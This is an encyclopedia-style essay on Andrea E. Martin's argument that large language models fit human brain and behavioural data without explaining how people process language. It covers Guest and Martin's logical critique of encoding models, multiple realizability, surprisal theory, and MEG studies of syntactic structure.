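# Andrea E. Martin's argument that large language models are not theories of human language

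## What Martin claims, and what counts as a theory of language

Andrea E. Martin is a cognitive scientist who studies how the brain turns speech into structured meaning. She leads the Language and Computation in Neural Systems group at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. According to the institute's profile *Andrea E. Martin*, much of her research asks how neural systems, whose activity unfolds over time, can produce the formal features of language, for example the grouping of words into phrases.

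Since at least 2021, Martin has also argued about large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, initially to predict the next word or word piece. LLMs also predict a good deal about people, such as how long readers spend on a word or how listeners' brains respond to it. Martin argues that this success does not by itself explain how people process language. In her view, an explanation has to account for the structure of language as well as its statistics. The statement that large language models are not theories of human language summarizes her position but is not her own wording.

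### From next words to brain recordings

Training an LLM starts with cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that followed in the text, then adjusts the network's internal weights slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. This process repeats many times. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, the philosophers Ladyman and Nefdt cite Llama 2, a 2023 model with 70 billion adjustable weights and 2 trillion tokens of training text. Developers usually train the network further afterwards, often on human ratings of its answers, but nobody has to write in a rule of grammar at any stage.

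Researchers use regression to relate the activity of such a network to that of a brain. They scan a person's brain while the person listens to a story. They then give the same story to an LLM and save the network's internal activity at each word as a long list of numbers, called features. For each small patch of brain, the regression finds the weighting of the features that best reproduces the recorded signal. The researchers fit these weightings on most of the recordings and test them on a stretch they held out. The score is usually the correlation between the predicted and measured signals.

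The result is an encoding model, and a high score means that something in the LLM's activity varies along with the brain's. Because the regression can select and reweight features, the LLM can score well without being organised like a brain. Alexander Huth, a neuroscientist who builds encoding models, called LLMs "extremely effective" at predicting brain responses in an abstract for Neurolang's October 2023 symposium, *Can we investigate linguistic modularity in the brain with non-modular NLP systems?* He then asked what they can tell us about how the brain works. Martin, who spoke at the same symposium, had already been giving her answer to that question for two years.

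### What Martin said, 2021 to 2023

The earliest of these statements comes from Martin (2021), *Boundary conditions for language in biological and artificial neural systems*, a talk given at MIT on 9 November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Martin said that "successful prediction is not an explanation". She accepted that measures of how expected a word is predict both behaviour and brain activity well, but said that people also understand things nobody would have expected, such as the phrase "marmoset getting a toothbrush head rub". She described language as statistical, because some expressions are more frequent than others, and also algebraic, because words combine into longer expressions. She argued that models built on associations alone cannot explain the algebraic part without extra machinery. The marmoset example is weak evidence against today's LLMs, which handle odd phrases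 easily. It does show that understanding a phrase is different from expecting it, so a theory of how people predict words is not yet a theory of how they understand them.

Martin ended the talk by warning that when a model of any kind performs well, that is no evidence that it has learned what its builders think it has, or that it works by the mechanism they had in mind. Different mechanisms can produce the same inputs and outputs, which is known as multiple realizability. She later put the point into formal logic with Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023). They argue that theories should be judged mainly on what they explain. Martin recalled in a June 2023 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 169 Andrea Martin*) that the paper grew out of a thread of frustrated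 tweets.

In that interview, Martin considered what people could mean when they call an LLM a good enough theory or model of language in the brain. Hardly anyone means that the brain is an LLM. Her most charitable reading was that two systems whose outputs correlate must share something important. She objected that earth-centred models, with enough added parameters, could predict the positions of the planets better than sun-centred ones, yet they were still wrong about the solar system.

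The history supports Martin a little less than that suggests. Ladyman and Nefdt note that Tycho Brahe's system, in which the sun circles the earth, was as accurate as Copernicus's sun-centred one but less accurate than Kepler's. So the model that fits best at a given time can have the wrong mechanism, which is all Martin's argument needs, but in the long run better prediction did go with a better account of the solar system.

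The interviewer then offered a rival view, which he attributed to the vision scientist Jim DiCarlo, that being able to predict and control something is the same as understanding it. Martin called that engineering. She said that a model that required the position of every atom in the universe might give perfect prediction and control but would give no understanding of the principles at work. This is probably the deepest disagreement in the debate, and data cannot settle it because the two sides disagree about what data should be used for.

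Martin's talk at the October symposium was titled "The lacunae of language models in the neuroscience of language". In her abstract, she calls prediction "insufficient (and unnecessary)" for explanatory force. "Unnecessary" is hard to reconcile with her paper with Guest from the same year, in which they call a good fit to data necessary but not sufficient. Perhaps she was distinguishing between predicting new data and fitting existing data. She also expects the brain's format for linguistic information to differ greatly both from what is inside an LLM and from the descriptions that formal linguists use, such as tree diagrams.

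### Theory, model, model system, tool

A theory is a set of claims meant to explain a capacity. A model is a formal or computational system that stands in for something in the world and links a theory to data. A model system is something scientists study in place of their real subject because they have reason to think the two work alike in the relevant way. Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, gives the example of mice in tumour research, which scientists use because mice share cancer-related pathways with humans. A tool needs no such likeness, so a psychologist can use an LLM to measure word probabilities without assuming that it processes language as people do.

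An example that doesn't involve brains shows most clearly what a model adds to a theory. In *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science* (2021), Guest and Martin asked readers to imagine a pizzeria that offers two 12-inch pizzas for the price of one 18-inch pizza. Many people think this is a good deal for someone who wants the most food. When a Twitter account pointed out that the single pizza is bigger than the other two combined, one user objected that two pizzas are more than one.

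The formal model is the area of a circle, π times the radius squared, times the number of pizzas. One 18-inch pizza has an area of about 254 square inches, while two 12-inch pizzas have a combined area of about 226. The people who were surprised had all learned the formula at school, but they were counting pizzas when they thought they were comparing areas. Only writing the model down and running it exposes the difference. Doing so also shows where people might reasonably disagree. Someone who mostly likes crust can replace area with circumference, and then the two small pizzas are the better choice, with about 75 inches of crust against 57.

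Guest and Martin use the pizza example to separate a theory (here, that the better order is the one with more food) from its specification in equations and its implementation in code. A theory can have any number of implementations, and a program can also give the right answer without implementing the theory. A program that always picks the widest pizza gets this order right without computing any areas, and its mistake shows only when the offer changes to three 12-inch pizzas, which total about 339 square inches. In this scheme, an LLM is an implementation, and it is known to implement a token predictor. The dispute is over whether it also implements a theory of human language.

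Much of the dispute uses the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for explaining an information-processing system. The computational level describes what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes its physical hardware. A calculator and a child with a pencil both add, so they match at the computational level. They differ at the algorithmic level if the calculator works in binary and the child in decimal, and they differ at the implementation level in any case. Linguists have mostly theorised at the computational level, where time plays no part. Martin told Brain Inspired that in practice the levels constrain one another, and that time can constrain all three. Her standard for an explanation is therefore demanding, and someone who accepts a theory at the computational level alone could require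 less of an LLM.

### Who calls LLMs theories, and why

*Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (Piantadosi, 2024) makes the boldest claim for LLMs, that they implement genuine theories of language. It argues against Noam Chomsky's generative tradition, which describes languages by formal rules and holds that part of the underlying system is innate. Piantadosi's main reason is that a single LLM handles so many aspects of language. Linguists have written many dissertations on agreement or on pronouns, while one LLM handles both and keeps a whole discourse coherent. Piantadosi also notes that models passed 90% accuracy years ago on puzzles such as working out what "it" refers to when a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because it is too large.

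Martin's argument directly contradicts this position, which infers a theory from performance. But Piantadosi has a second reason, which Martin does not answer as easily. LLMs resemble an existing family of linguistic theories that rely on memorised constructions and graded patterns instead of strict rules. If a system of roughly that kind can produce fluent language, it is harder to say that no such system could. This supports that family of theories, but it does not show that people work the same way.

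Katzir's *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* takes up the proposal to treat LLMs as theories and finds that they fail. In a later paper, Fox and Katzir support this verdict by arguing that good theories distinguish what speakers know from how they perform, distinguish what is correct from what is merely likely, and represent how words group into phrases. They find none of these features in LLMs and conclude that an LLM is not a scientific theory at all.

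In *Large Language Models*, Müller (2025) reaches the same conclusion but rejects their argument for it. Müller says that by that test, several schools of linguistics would have no theories either, when in fact they have theories that may be bad. The better reason is that a theory consists of statements that describe and explain, and a trained network contains no such statements. Müller imagines engineers building a perfect replica of a human brain. The replica would be a masterpiece of engineering and would do everything a human subject does in an experiment, but linguists would have to study it just as they now study people.

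Martin's argument is compatible with both Katzir's and Müller's but establishes less than either. It shows that good prediction is not enough to make an LLM an explanation, but not that LLMs get language wrong or that no network could ever embody a theory. In the interview, Martin granted that LLMs might share the brain's mechanisms for language, and denied only that this follows from the match in behaviour. The closest published argument to Martin's main point is probably in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023), which also argues that a scientific theory has to explain and not only predict.

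Ladyman and Nefdt ask whether LLMs can be scientific models of language, rather than theories of it, and reach a more favourable answer. Scientists use plenty of models that represent no causes or mechanisms. A good model can instead capture "modal structure", roughly what is possible, likely or necessary in a system, as opposed to what merely happened. An LLM's probabilities for sentences that nobody has yet uttered carry information of this kind. Like Martin, Ladyman and Nefdt cite the earth-centred models, but for nearly the opposite purpose. Those models were wrong about what sits in the middle, yet they captured real regularities and so counted as scientific models to some extent. Martin could accept almost all of this, because she is looking for mechanisms, and Ladyman and Nefdt allow that LLMs may not reveal them.

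Futrell and Mahowald's position in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2025) is the hardest to place. They say that LLMs are not a complete theory of language, that nobody has one, and that LLMs do not replace linguistic theory. None of this conflicts with Martin's argument. But they also say that LLMs "serve as model systems" and as working proofs of concept for theories built on usage and graded patterns. Martin's argument does not challenge their use as proofs of concept, which only have to work. She objects to treating them as model systems, because that requires grounds for thinking that LLMs and human language work alike. She told Brain Inspired that calling an LLM a model organism for language is a bit like replacing the laboratory mouse with a record of all the things mice do.

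Resnik raises the same objection at each of Marr's levels. At the level of hardware, LLMs are clearly not models of the brain, and their designers gave up on biological likeness long ago. At the level of algorithms, the case for LLMs assumes that systems facing the same hard problem converge on similar solutions, but sharks hunt fish using electric fields while dolphins use echoes. Resnik also imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written and become superb conversationalists within a year, and he sees no reason to expect their brains to work like ours. At the top level, someone would still have to connect the LLM's single computation to the many specialised processes that evolution has patched together. The alien example is a good reason not to assume that LLMs resemble us, though it does not rule out finding a resemblance by examining how LLMs work internally.

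Resnik is happy to keep LLMs as tools, and so is Martin, who said that deep learning can help her group break brain recordings down into parts. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, goes further and rejects all their arguments that LLMs are useful for understanding language, because it holds that human language is a fundamentally different kind of computational system. Martin's argument doesn't require this position. Some researchers who fit LLMs to brain data already accept her premise. In the abstract for the 2023 symposium, Huth warned that models trained to solve different problems can develop similar internal representations, and named multiple realizability as the reason not to infer the brain's goal from the model's.

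## Why matching human data does not show how people process language

Huth's warning about multiple realizability is also central to Guest and Martin's 2023 paper, the most detailed version of Martin's case against inferring a mechanism from a good fit. The paper is about artificial neural networks in general, and many of its examples come from vision research. Guest and Martin collected sentences in which researchers inferred a claim about the brain from a correlation, then translated the reasoning into formal logic to see whether it holds.

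### The argument written out

One of these sentences comes from a 2015 paper by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who concluded that models which predict brain scans provide "a suitable computational basis" for visual processing in the brain. Guest and Martin generalise the reasoning like this:

- If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then it does what humans do.
- This model correlates with human behaviour or brain data.
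- Therefore, this model does what humans do.

Logicians call this form modus ponens: if P then Q; P; therefore Q. It is valid, meaning that true premises guarantee a true conclusion. The second premise is only a measurement, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the first, and Guest and Martin say that nobody explicitly believes the first about anything as complex as the brain. They cite a cautionary paper by Meijer, who found that the activity of neurons in a mouse's brain correlates with the price of a cryptocurrency.

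Adversarial images are a more serious counterexample. Engineers can alter the pixels of a panda photograph so slightly that people notice nothing, yet a neural network labels the new picture a gibbon. The network still correlates with human data on ordinary photographs, but it clearly does not do what humans do. Anyone who keeps the first premise must conclude, by modus tollens (if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P), that the network never correlated with human data. Researchers instead usually say that the network needs different training or an extra mechanism, and they go on comparing it with people, so in effect they apply the premise only when a model succeeds.

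A researcher could avoid the problem by claiming only that the network does some of what humans do. This claim is much easier to believe, and the panda example doesn't refute it. But the researcher then has to say which part the network shares with people, and the correlation alone isn't enough to identify that part.

Guest and Martin accept that if a model does what people do, it will correlate with human data. Inferring a shared mechanism from a correlation, however, is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If it rained last night, the street is wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have washed it.

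If a model that does what people do must match human data, then a model that doesn't match the data doesn't do what people do. Mismatches should therefore count for more than matches, but researchers do nearly the opposite. In practice, one mismatch is seldom conclusive, because the training data or the measurement may be at fault.

It is less clear how many researchers commit the fallacy. Some of the researchers Guest and Martin quote wrote only that a model "may provide a good analog" to the human system, and Guest and Martin describe the misuse of logic as possible. In a footnote they add that they "do not advocate applying deductive inference rules to problems of induction". Their formal argument therefore shows that a match with human data does not prove that a model processes language as people do, but it cannot show how much a match should raise anyone's confidence that it does.

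### Two ways to add

A model can match human data without processing language the way people do, because different mechanisms can give the same results. Suppose two programs add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. One stores a table of all 10,000 possible sums and looks up the answer. The other stores only the 100 sums of single digits and carries a one when a column reaches ten. Someone who saw only their answers to every problem would find a perfect correlation but would not learn how either program works.

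Other tests would distinguish the table from the carrying program. The carrying program can use the same method to add 247 + 138, which isn't in the table. It also needs an extra step for 47 + 38 that it doesn't need for 41 + 32, and if it drops the carry it answers 75. Researchers can therefore still learn about mechanisms despite multiple realizability, but they have to look at cases where the candidates behave differently, such as new problems, timing and typical errors.

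Guest and Martin compare two mantelpiece clocks that look the same from outside, one clockwork and one digital. Both show the time, but it would be silly to infer that the digital clock needs winding because the clockwork one does. They borrow an idea from the philosopher John Norton, who holds that facts about the subject, rather than the form of the argument, make such inferences reasonable. A chemist can infer the melting point of every sample of an element from a single sample, because an element is uniform, but can't do the same with wax, because waxes differ in what they contain.

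Norton's idea also helps with the comparison between monkey and human brains, which Guest and Martin put in the same logical form as the neural network case. Activity in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, correlates with activity in the corresponding human region, and researchers have concluded that both species make the same distinctions between categories. The correlation alone proves no more than it does for a neural network, but monkeys and humans have a common ancestor, which makes a shared mechanism likely before anyone measures brain activity. LLMs share no ancestor with us, though they do learn from text that people wrote. That gives us good reason to expect similar output, but much weaker reason to expect similar processing.

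### Epicycles and flexible models

The earth-centred astronomers in Martin's comparison explained the planets' odd movements with epicycles, which are circles whose centres travel along other circles. With enough circles of the right sizes and speeds, an astronomer can reproduce practically any repeating path. Mathematicians now use the same method, called Fourier series. Because epicycles are flexible enough to fit almost any orbit, their fit to the real ones is little evidence that they correctly explain how planets move.

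It isn't obvious that LLMs are flexible in this way. Llama 2, by its published figures, was trained on nearly 29 tokens per weight, which does not fit the common complaint that neural networks have more parameters than data points and so could memorise their training data.

Excess flexibility is more likely to come from the regression that predicts brain activity from an LLM's features. Testing on held-out recordings protects against fitting noise, but the LLM's hundreds or thousands of features may still hold so much information about a story that the regression can use some of it to predict activity in almost any part of the brain.

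The history of astronomy also shows that evidence helps decide between theories when they disagree about what will be observed. More precise measurements of the planets' positions could never have decided between Copernicus's and Tycho's systems, which were equally accurate. In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus has a full set of phases, like the moon. This refuted Ptolemy's earth-centred system, in which Venus could only appear as a crescent, but not Tycho's, in which Venus circles the sun. Evidence against Tycho's system came later, including James Bradley's discovery in the 1720s that the stars appear to shift slightly as the earth moves. Likewise, a higher encoding score helps decide between accounts of the brain only if rival accounts predict a lower one.

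### How much a good fit is worth

The best objection to Guest and Martin is that scientists hardly ever have proof, so they infer to the best explanation (abduction). A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash is affirming the consequent and is often right. It would be quite a coincidence if a network trained on text predicted brain activity while sharing nothing with the brain, so perhaps a shared way of processing language is the best explanation. *Linguistics and Human Brain*, a review from February 2026, takes the middle position that the match between LLMs and brains is more than a correlation and can help constrain theories, but does not automatically reveal a mechanism.

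Guest and Martin largely accept this. They point out that abduction has the same logical form as affirming the consequent, and they recommend it anyway. But they say choosing the best explanation works only when there are good explanations to choose from, and they suspect their field doesn't have them yet. They also advise researchers to write out how they reason from a model to the brain, and to separate what a system does from how it does it. For example, an LLM and a listener both use context to work out whether "cold" refers to the weather or to someone's personality, but the LLM does this using an exact record of what may be thousands of tokens, which no listener has.

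A calculation with invented numbers shows what the disagreement comes down to. Suppose that, before seeing any data, someone gives a probability of 0.1 to the idea that an LLM and the brain share a mechanism. If they do share one, the LLM will fit the brain data with probability 0.9. Call the probability that an LLM with a different mechanism would fit anyway r. After a good fit, Bayes' rule gives:

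probability of a shared mechanism = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × r)

If r is 0.6, the probability of a shared mechanism is about 0.14, so the good fit has barely changed it. If r is 0.05, the probability is about 0.67, and a shared mechanism has gone from unlikely to more likely than not. The fit is equally good in both cases, but the chance of getting it without a shared mechanism is different.

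Repeating the experiment with ten more stories adds less evidence than it seems to, because a rival that fits one story will probably fit the others too. A failure to fit would be more informative when r is 0.6, since it would cut the probability from 0.1 to about 0.03.

Fit is evidence, as the objection says, but Guest and Martin are right that it may be very weak evidence. Which point matters more depends on r, which researchers can investigate by testing rivals and sham data in the same way. One such test bears on a proposal by the neuroscientist Mariya Toneva. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026), she accepts that nobody built LLMs to explain the brain, but argues that scientists can learn from altering them. One method is brain-tuning, in which researchers train an LLM further so that its internal activity becomes more like recorded brain activity.

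*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) describes a language model trained on 627 sentences while its internal activity was also trained to resemble people's fMRI responses to the same sentences. The researchers scored, from 0 to 1, how similarly the model and the brain arrange the sentences relative to one another. The score was 0.095 without the fMRI training and 0.337 with it.

They then repeated the training with two sham targets, once with the brain responses shuffled so that they no longer matched their sentences and once with random noise. Both versions reached 0.31, so most of the improvement didn't depend on pairing each sentence with its own brain response. The result doesn't give a value of r for encoding models in general, because the scores come from the training sentences and ordinary LLMs aren't trained to match brain responses. It does show how misleading a rise in similarity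 can be without a sham comparison.

Other evidence points towards a lower r. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) found that correlations between LLMs and fMRI responses persist when the number of dimensions is much smaller, so they are not just a side effect of having many features. The correlations are also specific to models trained on human language, which rules out the idea that any large network would produce them. It remains possible, and is harder to rule out, that any system that has learned the regularities of human text will fit the brain fairly well, whatever its mechanism.

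Those regularities can mislead researchers about the brain too. An article in eLife, *Language Models*, describes how Schönmann and colleagues reanalysed data that others had taken as direct evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words, and could explain the data without assuming prediction. Jia (2026) also argues mainly for controls like these. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* compares LLM features with baselines made from nuisance variables and concludes that prediction scores are not enough.

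### What brains and LLMs might share

Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious recent case that LLMs really resemble brains. In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, published in *Neuron* in October 2026, they argue that both represent language as patterns of activity spread over many units, which neuroscientists call a population code, and that both learn statistical patterns from context instead of rules.

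Nastase and colleagues argue that LLMs and the brain have converged on a similar format for representing language. They do not commit the fallacy, because they write that a successful encoding model "does not, alone, demonstrate the brain employs a similar architecture or algorithm". They also list several differences, including that a person would need thousands of years to read a recent GPT model's training text, and that most text-based LLMs have nothing like the brain's fine-grained timing or rhythms.

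Some of their support for this claim comes from recordings of individual neurons in language areas rather than from LLMs. The recordings show that a single neuron responds to a mixture of linguistic features, as one would expect from a population code. The brain uses similar codes for vision and the control of movement. This makes the claim more believable but less informative about language, because a population code can't be what makes language different from vision or movement.

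Guest and Martin raised much the same problem in 2023. A deep network applies a nonlinear transformation to its input, and the brain must do so too. But because that is true of everything the brain does, it explains neither what the brain computes nor how. Nastase and colleagues could answer that their other principle provides the missing explanation, since LLMs show that learning from context is enough to produce fluent language. From this important result about what is possible, they conclude that "perhaps the brain does not need" the formal constructs of linguistics either, and they are right to be tentative. Martin told Brain Inspired that even if structure did emerge from statistics, which she doubts, someone would still have to explain how that happened and what it tells us about humans.

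The two sides disagree more directly about the word "plausible". Nastase and colleagues call LLMs "cognitively plausible models" of the brain's language computations. Guest and Martin had objected to such phrases, arguing that nobody yet knows the brain's mechanisms, so nobody can say how close a model comes to them. Their objection seems a little too strict, because scientists already know that people can't keep thousands of words in exact order, and that is enough to count against the plausibility of an LLM's ability to do so.

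Language researchers have less to check their models against than vision researchers do. Neuroscientists already had an account of the stages of visual processing in the brain, so they could compare a network's layers with those stages. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that nobody understands the stages of language processing well enough to do the same, so researchers currently have no criterion for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation. Comparing sequences instead of single scores is a partial substitute. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports that brain responses and the successive representations in several LLMs partly follow the same course. A whole sequence would be harder for a different mechanism to match than a single score, but it is still unclear which principles would produce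 the similarity.

### Using LLMs as instruments

Huth's approach avoids much of this dispute because it uses LLMs as a research tool. A researcher can use an LLM to find out what information a part of the brain carries without assuming that the brain was built to predict the next word.

In a 2025 study, Singh, Antonello, Huth and colleagues had an AI system answer plain-language questions about each moment of the stories that people heard in an fMRI scanner, then used the answers to predict the recordings of their brain activity. They cut the list to 35 questions. In a review of the study in *Open reviews* (2026), Nastase describes the predictions as surprisingly good and on par with those from an LLM's internal activity, which has many more dimensions.

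This is an example of multiple realizability in brain data. A list of 35 answers and an LLM's internal activity are very different descriptions of a story, yet they predict the scans about equally well, so we can't tell from the score which is closer to the brain's own format. A high score for an LLM's features is therefore poor evidence that the brain needs so many dimensions. The result doesn't refute the population code that Nastase and colleagues propose, because fMRI combines the activity of huge numbers of neurons and their case also rests on recordings from single neurons.

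Another advantage of the questions is that people can understand them. If a question helps to predict activity in one region but not in another, researchers learn something specific about what the two regions respond to, which others can try to disprove. The method maps where in the brain different kinds of information appear. It does not assume that the brain itself uses the 35 questions, and it leaves open how the brain extracts that information from a stream of sound.

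## What word predictability can and cannot explain

Thirty-five answers per moment is a lot of detail compared with surprisal, which describes each word of a story with a single number. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 has a surprisal of 4 bits. LLMs are a convenient source of surprisal values because they already calculate the probabilities.

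Readers spend longer on words with higher surprisal, and brain responses vary with it too. Surprisal theory, which goes back to work by John Hale and Roger Levy in the 2000s, explains this as the effort of updating one's expectations. Suppose a listener is considering 16 equally likely continuations of a sentence, and the next word rules out all but one. The remaining continuation is now 16 times as probable as before, and the base-2 logarithm of 16 is 4, which is the word's surprisal. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* states generally that a word's surprisal equals the size of the shift it causes in the listener's expectations.

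The logarithm makes the theory testable. A drop in probability from 1/2 to 1/4 adds one bit of surprisal, and so does a drop from 1/100 to 1/200, so both should slow a reader equally. If reading time depended linearly on probability, the first drop would have 50 times the effect of the second. Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, cite large studies in several languages that support surprisal, but also one by Brothers and Kuperberg that found a linear effect of probability.

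In the example, the surprisal would be 4 bits whether the 16 continuations were strings of words, sentence trees or meanings. Futrell, Gibson and Levy consider it an advantage that the theory is "representation-agnostic" in this way, but Martin considers it the main problem because she wants to know what listeners represent.

### What goes into a surprisal value

Slaats and Martin (2025), in *What's Surprising About Surprisal*, used simulations to find out why surprisal predicts human data so well. They wrote a miniature grammar with 27 words and four parts of speech, which generates sentences like "the farmer that finds a toddler loves a scientist". They trained a small neural network on these sentences and a second on the same sentences with the words in each shuffled. Both networks were LSTMs, an older kind of language model than today's LLMs.

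Both networks then assigned a surprisal to every word in a set of new, grammatical sentences. The average was 1.86 bits for the network trained on proper sentences and 2.88 for the one trained on shuffled sentences, so learning word order made the words more predictable. But the two networks' values had a correlation of 0.92. Most of the variation from word to word came from how common each word was, which shuffling doesn't change. The result was similar for 700,000 words of English subtitles, where the averages were 6.42 and 7.00 bits and the correlation was 0.91.

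Slaats and Martin also trained networks on two altered versions of the miniature language and tested them on the original sentences. Training on a version that puts the verb last raised the average surprisal from 1.86 to 3.29 bits. Keeping the grammar but making three words twice as frequent as others of their kind raised it only to 1.91. Changes in grammar and vocabulary thus both affect the same number, and a change in topic would too. A researcher who finds that surprisal predicts a brain response therefore can't tell whether syntax, meaning or word frequency drives the response.

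This also makes comparisons between surprisal and syntax unfair. To build a syntactic predictor, researchers have to choose a theory of grammar and a parsing strategy, and usually have to assume that listeners never misparse a sentence. Any of these choices may be wrong. Surprisal is estimated directly from text and reflects, to some degree, everything that affects which word comes next. If it outperforms the syntactic predictor, that doesn't show that the brain does without syntax.

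Slaats and Martin illustrate the mixture in single words with the Dutch sentence "Er lag een … op straat" ("There lay a … in the street"). They completed it with four nouns and calculated each noun's surprisal with a model that uses only the two words before it.

| Noun | Grammatical after "een" ("a")? | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| man ("man") | yes | 7.1 bits |
| mannen ("men") | no | 14.9 bits |
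| goudvis ("goldfish", singular) | yes | 15.4 bits |
| goudvissen ("goldfish", plural) | no | 21.9 bits |

"A men" is ungrammatical but slightly less surprising than "a goldfish", which anyone can understand. We therefore can't tell from a surprisal of about 15 bits whether a phrase is ungrammatical or just unusual. The example is a weaker objection to language models themselves, though. Switching to the plural makes "man" about 220 times less likely and "goldfish" about 90 times less likely, so even this simple model's probabilities reflect the grammar when we compare two forms of the same noun. Linguists often test LLMs with pairs like these to reduce the effect of word frequency.

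Another of their simulations is less persuasive, because few people would claim that one can work out a language's grammar from a list of surprisal values. They asked whether a classifier could tell English from Spanish using only those values. Given ten values at a time, it was right 74.1% of the time, but it reached 84.2% when the networks had learned from shuffled sentences, so it can't have been relying on word order to tell the languages apart.

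None of these simulations used an LLM, and Slaats and Martin say that other architectures would give different numbers. An LLM uses far more context, so word frequency probably accounts for less of its surprisal. Slaats and Martin's main argument still holds, because even a better estimate of a word's probability combines every reason the word was likely. Calculating the surprisal of parts of speech instead of words, as *Hierarchical structure guides rapid linguistic predictions during naturalistic listening* does, partly solves this problem by removing much of the influence of meaning.

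Slaats and Martin propose that surprisal is a cue. A surprising word may signal that a new phrase is starting, much as a pause does, but something else has to build the phrase. They compare prediction without understanding to walking past a three-word sign in a foreign country every day. You can learn to predict the third word from the first two and still have no idea what the sign means. They are less clear about how important surprisal should be to a theory. In their conclusion, they warn that treating it as a theoretical object may distract from explanation, but in the abstract they write that it "must play a key role" as one. Perhaps they mean that a theory should include surprisal but also needs more than that.

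We can learn more about mechanism from the cases where surprisal fails than from those where it succeeds. Readers slow down a lot when a sentence turns out to have a different structure from the one they assumed, as in "the horse raced past the barn fell". Nair and Phillips cite a large study by Huang and colleagues, who found no evidence that LLM surprisal explains this difficulty. If that holds up, revising a structure takes effort beyond that of encountering an unlikely word.

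### Structure alongside statistics

Martin's group has looked for such additional effects in the brain. In *The structure and statistics of language jointly shape cross-frequency neural dynamics*, Weissbart and Martin (2024) recorded 25 native Dutch speakers with magnetoencephalography (MEG). MEG measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity and tracks that activity over time much more precisely than fMRI. The participants listened to 49 minutes of Dutch fairy tales and 21 minutes of stories in French, a language they did not understand.

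Weissbart and Martin described each Dutch word with four numbers. The language model GPT-2 provided the word's surprisal and the entropy at that point, which is the average surprisal of all possible next words and measures how uncertain the continuation is. Sentence trees provided the word's depth in the tree and the number of phrases it completes. The researchers used these numbers, the loudness of the speech, and the times at which words began to predict the MEG signal. For comparison, they scrambled the values of the features under test but kept their timing, so that every model had the same number of predictors.

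Both pairs of features improved the predictions, and all four together did better than either pair in every frequency band. The choice of features had a clear effect overall (χ² = 231.65, p < 0.001). The tree features did slightly better than the GPT-2 features in the delta band (slow activity of about 0.5 to 4 cycles per second), but the two pairs did not differ significantly in the other bands.

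Coopmans, de Hoop and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific neural dynamics extend syntax into the time domain*, asked more specifically when listeners build structure. They compared three parsing methods that produce the same tree but build it at different times. For "the boy sleeps", a top-down parser, which sets up phrases in advance, takes three steps before "the", one before "boy" and two before "sleeps". A bottom-up parser, which builds a phrase only once all its parts have appeared, takes one, two and three steps at those words. A left-corner parser, which sets up a phrase once its first part has appeared, takes two steps at each word.

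Coopmans and colleagues drew trees by hand for 791 sentences (8,551 words) and used the step counts to predict delta-band activity in 24 Dutch listeners. Their models already included the sound of the speech, word frequency, surprisal and entropy, so the counts could improve the predictions only by explaining activity that these did not. All three counts did, and the top-down count improved them most. Its effect appeared in three areas of the left hemisphere linked to syntax, with t-values of 5.54 in the inferior frontal gyrus, 5.04 in the posterior temporal lobe and 3.50 in the anterior temporal lobe.

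Dividing these t-values by the square root of the number of listeners gives standardised effects of about 1.1, 1.0 and 0.7. These are substantial, but they measure how consistently the count helped across listeners, not how much of the brain signal it explained. The study is probably not an independent replication of Weissbart and Martin's, since both used nine segments of Andersen and Grimm stories lasting 49 minutes in total, and the groups of listeners are nearly the same size.

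### Holding these studies to Martin's standard

These studies also infer something about processing from a good fit, so Martin's objection to encoding models applies to them, because counts of phrases could predict brain activity even if the brain doesn't build phrases. In a similar earlier case, in 2016, Ding and colleagues found brain activity that kept time with the phrases and sentences in speech, and took it as a sign that the brain was building them. Slaats and Martin point out that later studies produced similar effects using only the probabilities of one item following another.

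Coopmans and colleagues mostly keep to the standard. They write that a good fit for the top-down count doesn't mean that the brain builds sentences from the top of a tree, and that their results don't show what computations the areas perform. They also tested whether the rhythm and melody of speech, which tend to mark the ends of phrases, could explain the effects instead. Adding a measure of these boundaries weakened the bottom-up and left-corner effects but left the top-down effect intact.

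Weissbart and Martin likewise say that they are not proposing a particular parser. But they conclude that the brain processes structure and statistics in parallel, and suggest that a coupling between slow and fast brain rhythms is a core mechanism for doing so. The better fit of the combined model doesn't establish either claim. By the standard Martin applies to LLMs, both are hypotheses that still need testing against rivals.

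We know what the step counts measure, which is an advantage over an LLM's features. When one parser fits better than another that builds the same tree, the most likely reason is timing, and other researchers can check this in a language with a different word order. But when one LLM scores higher than another, the difference could have many causes.

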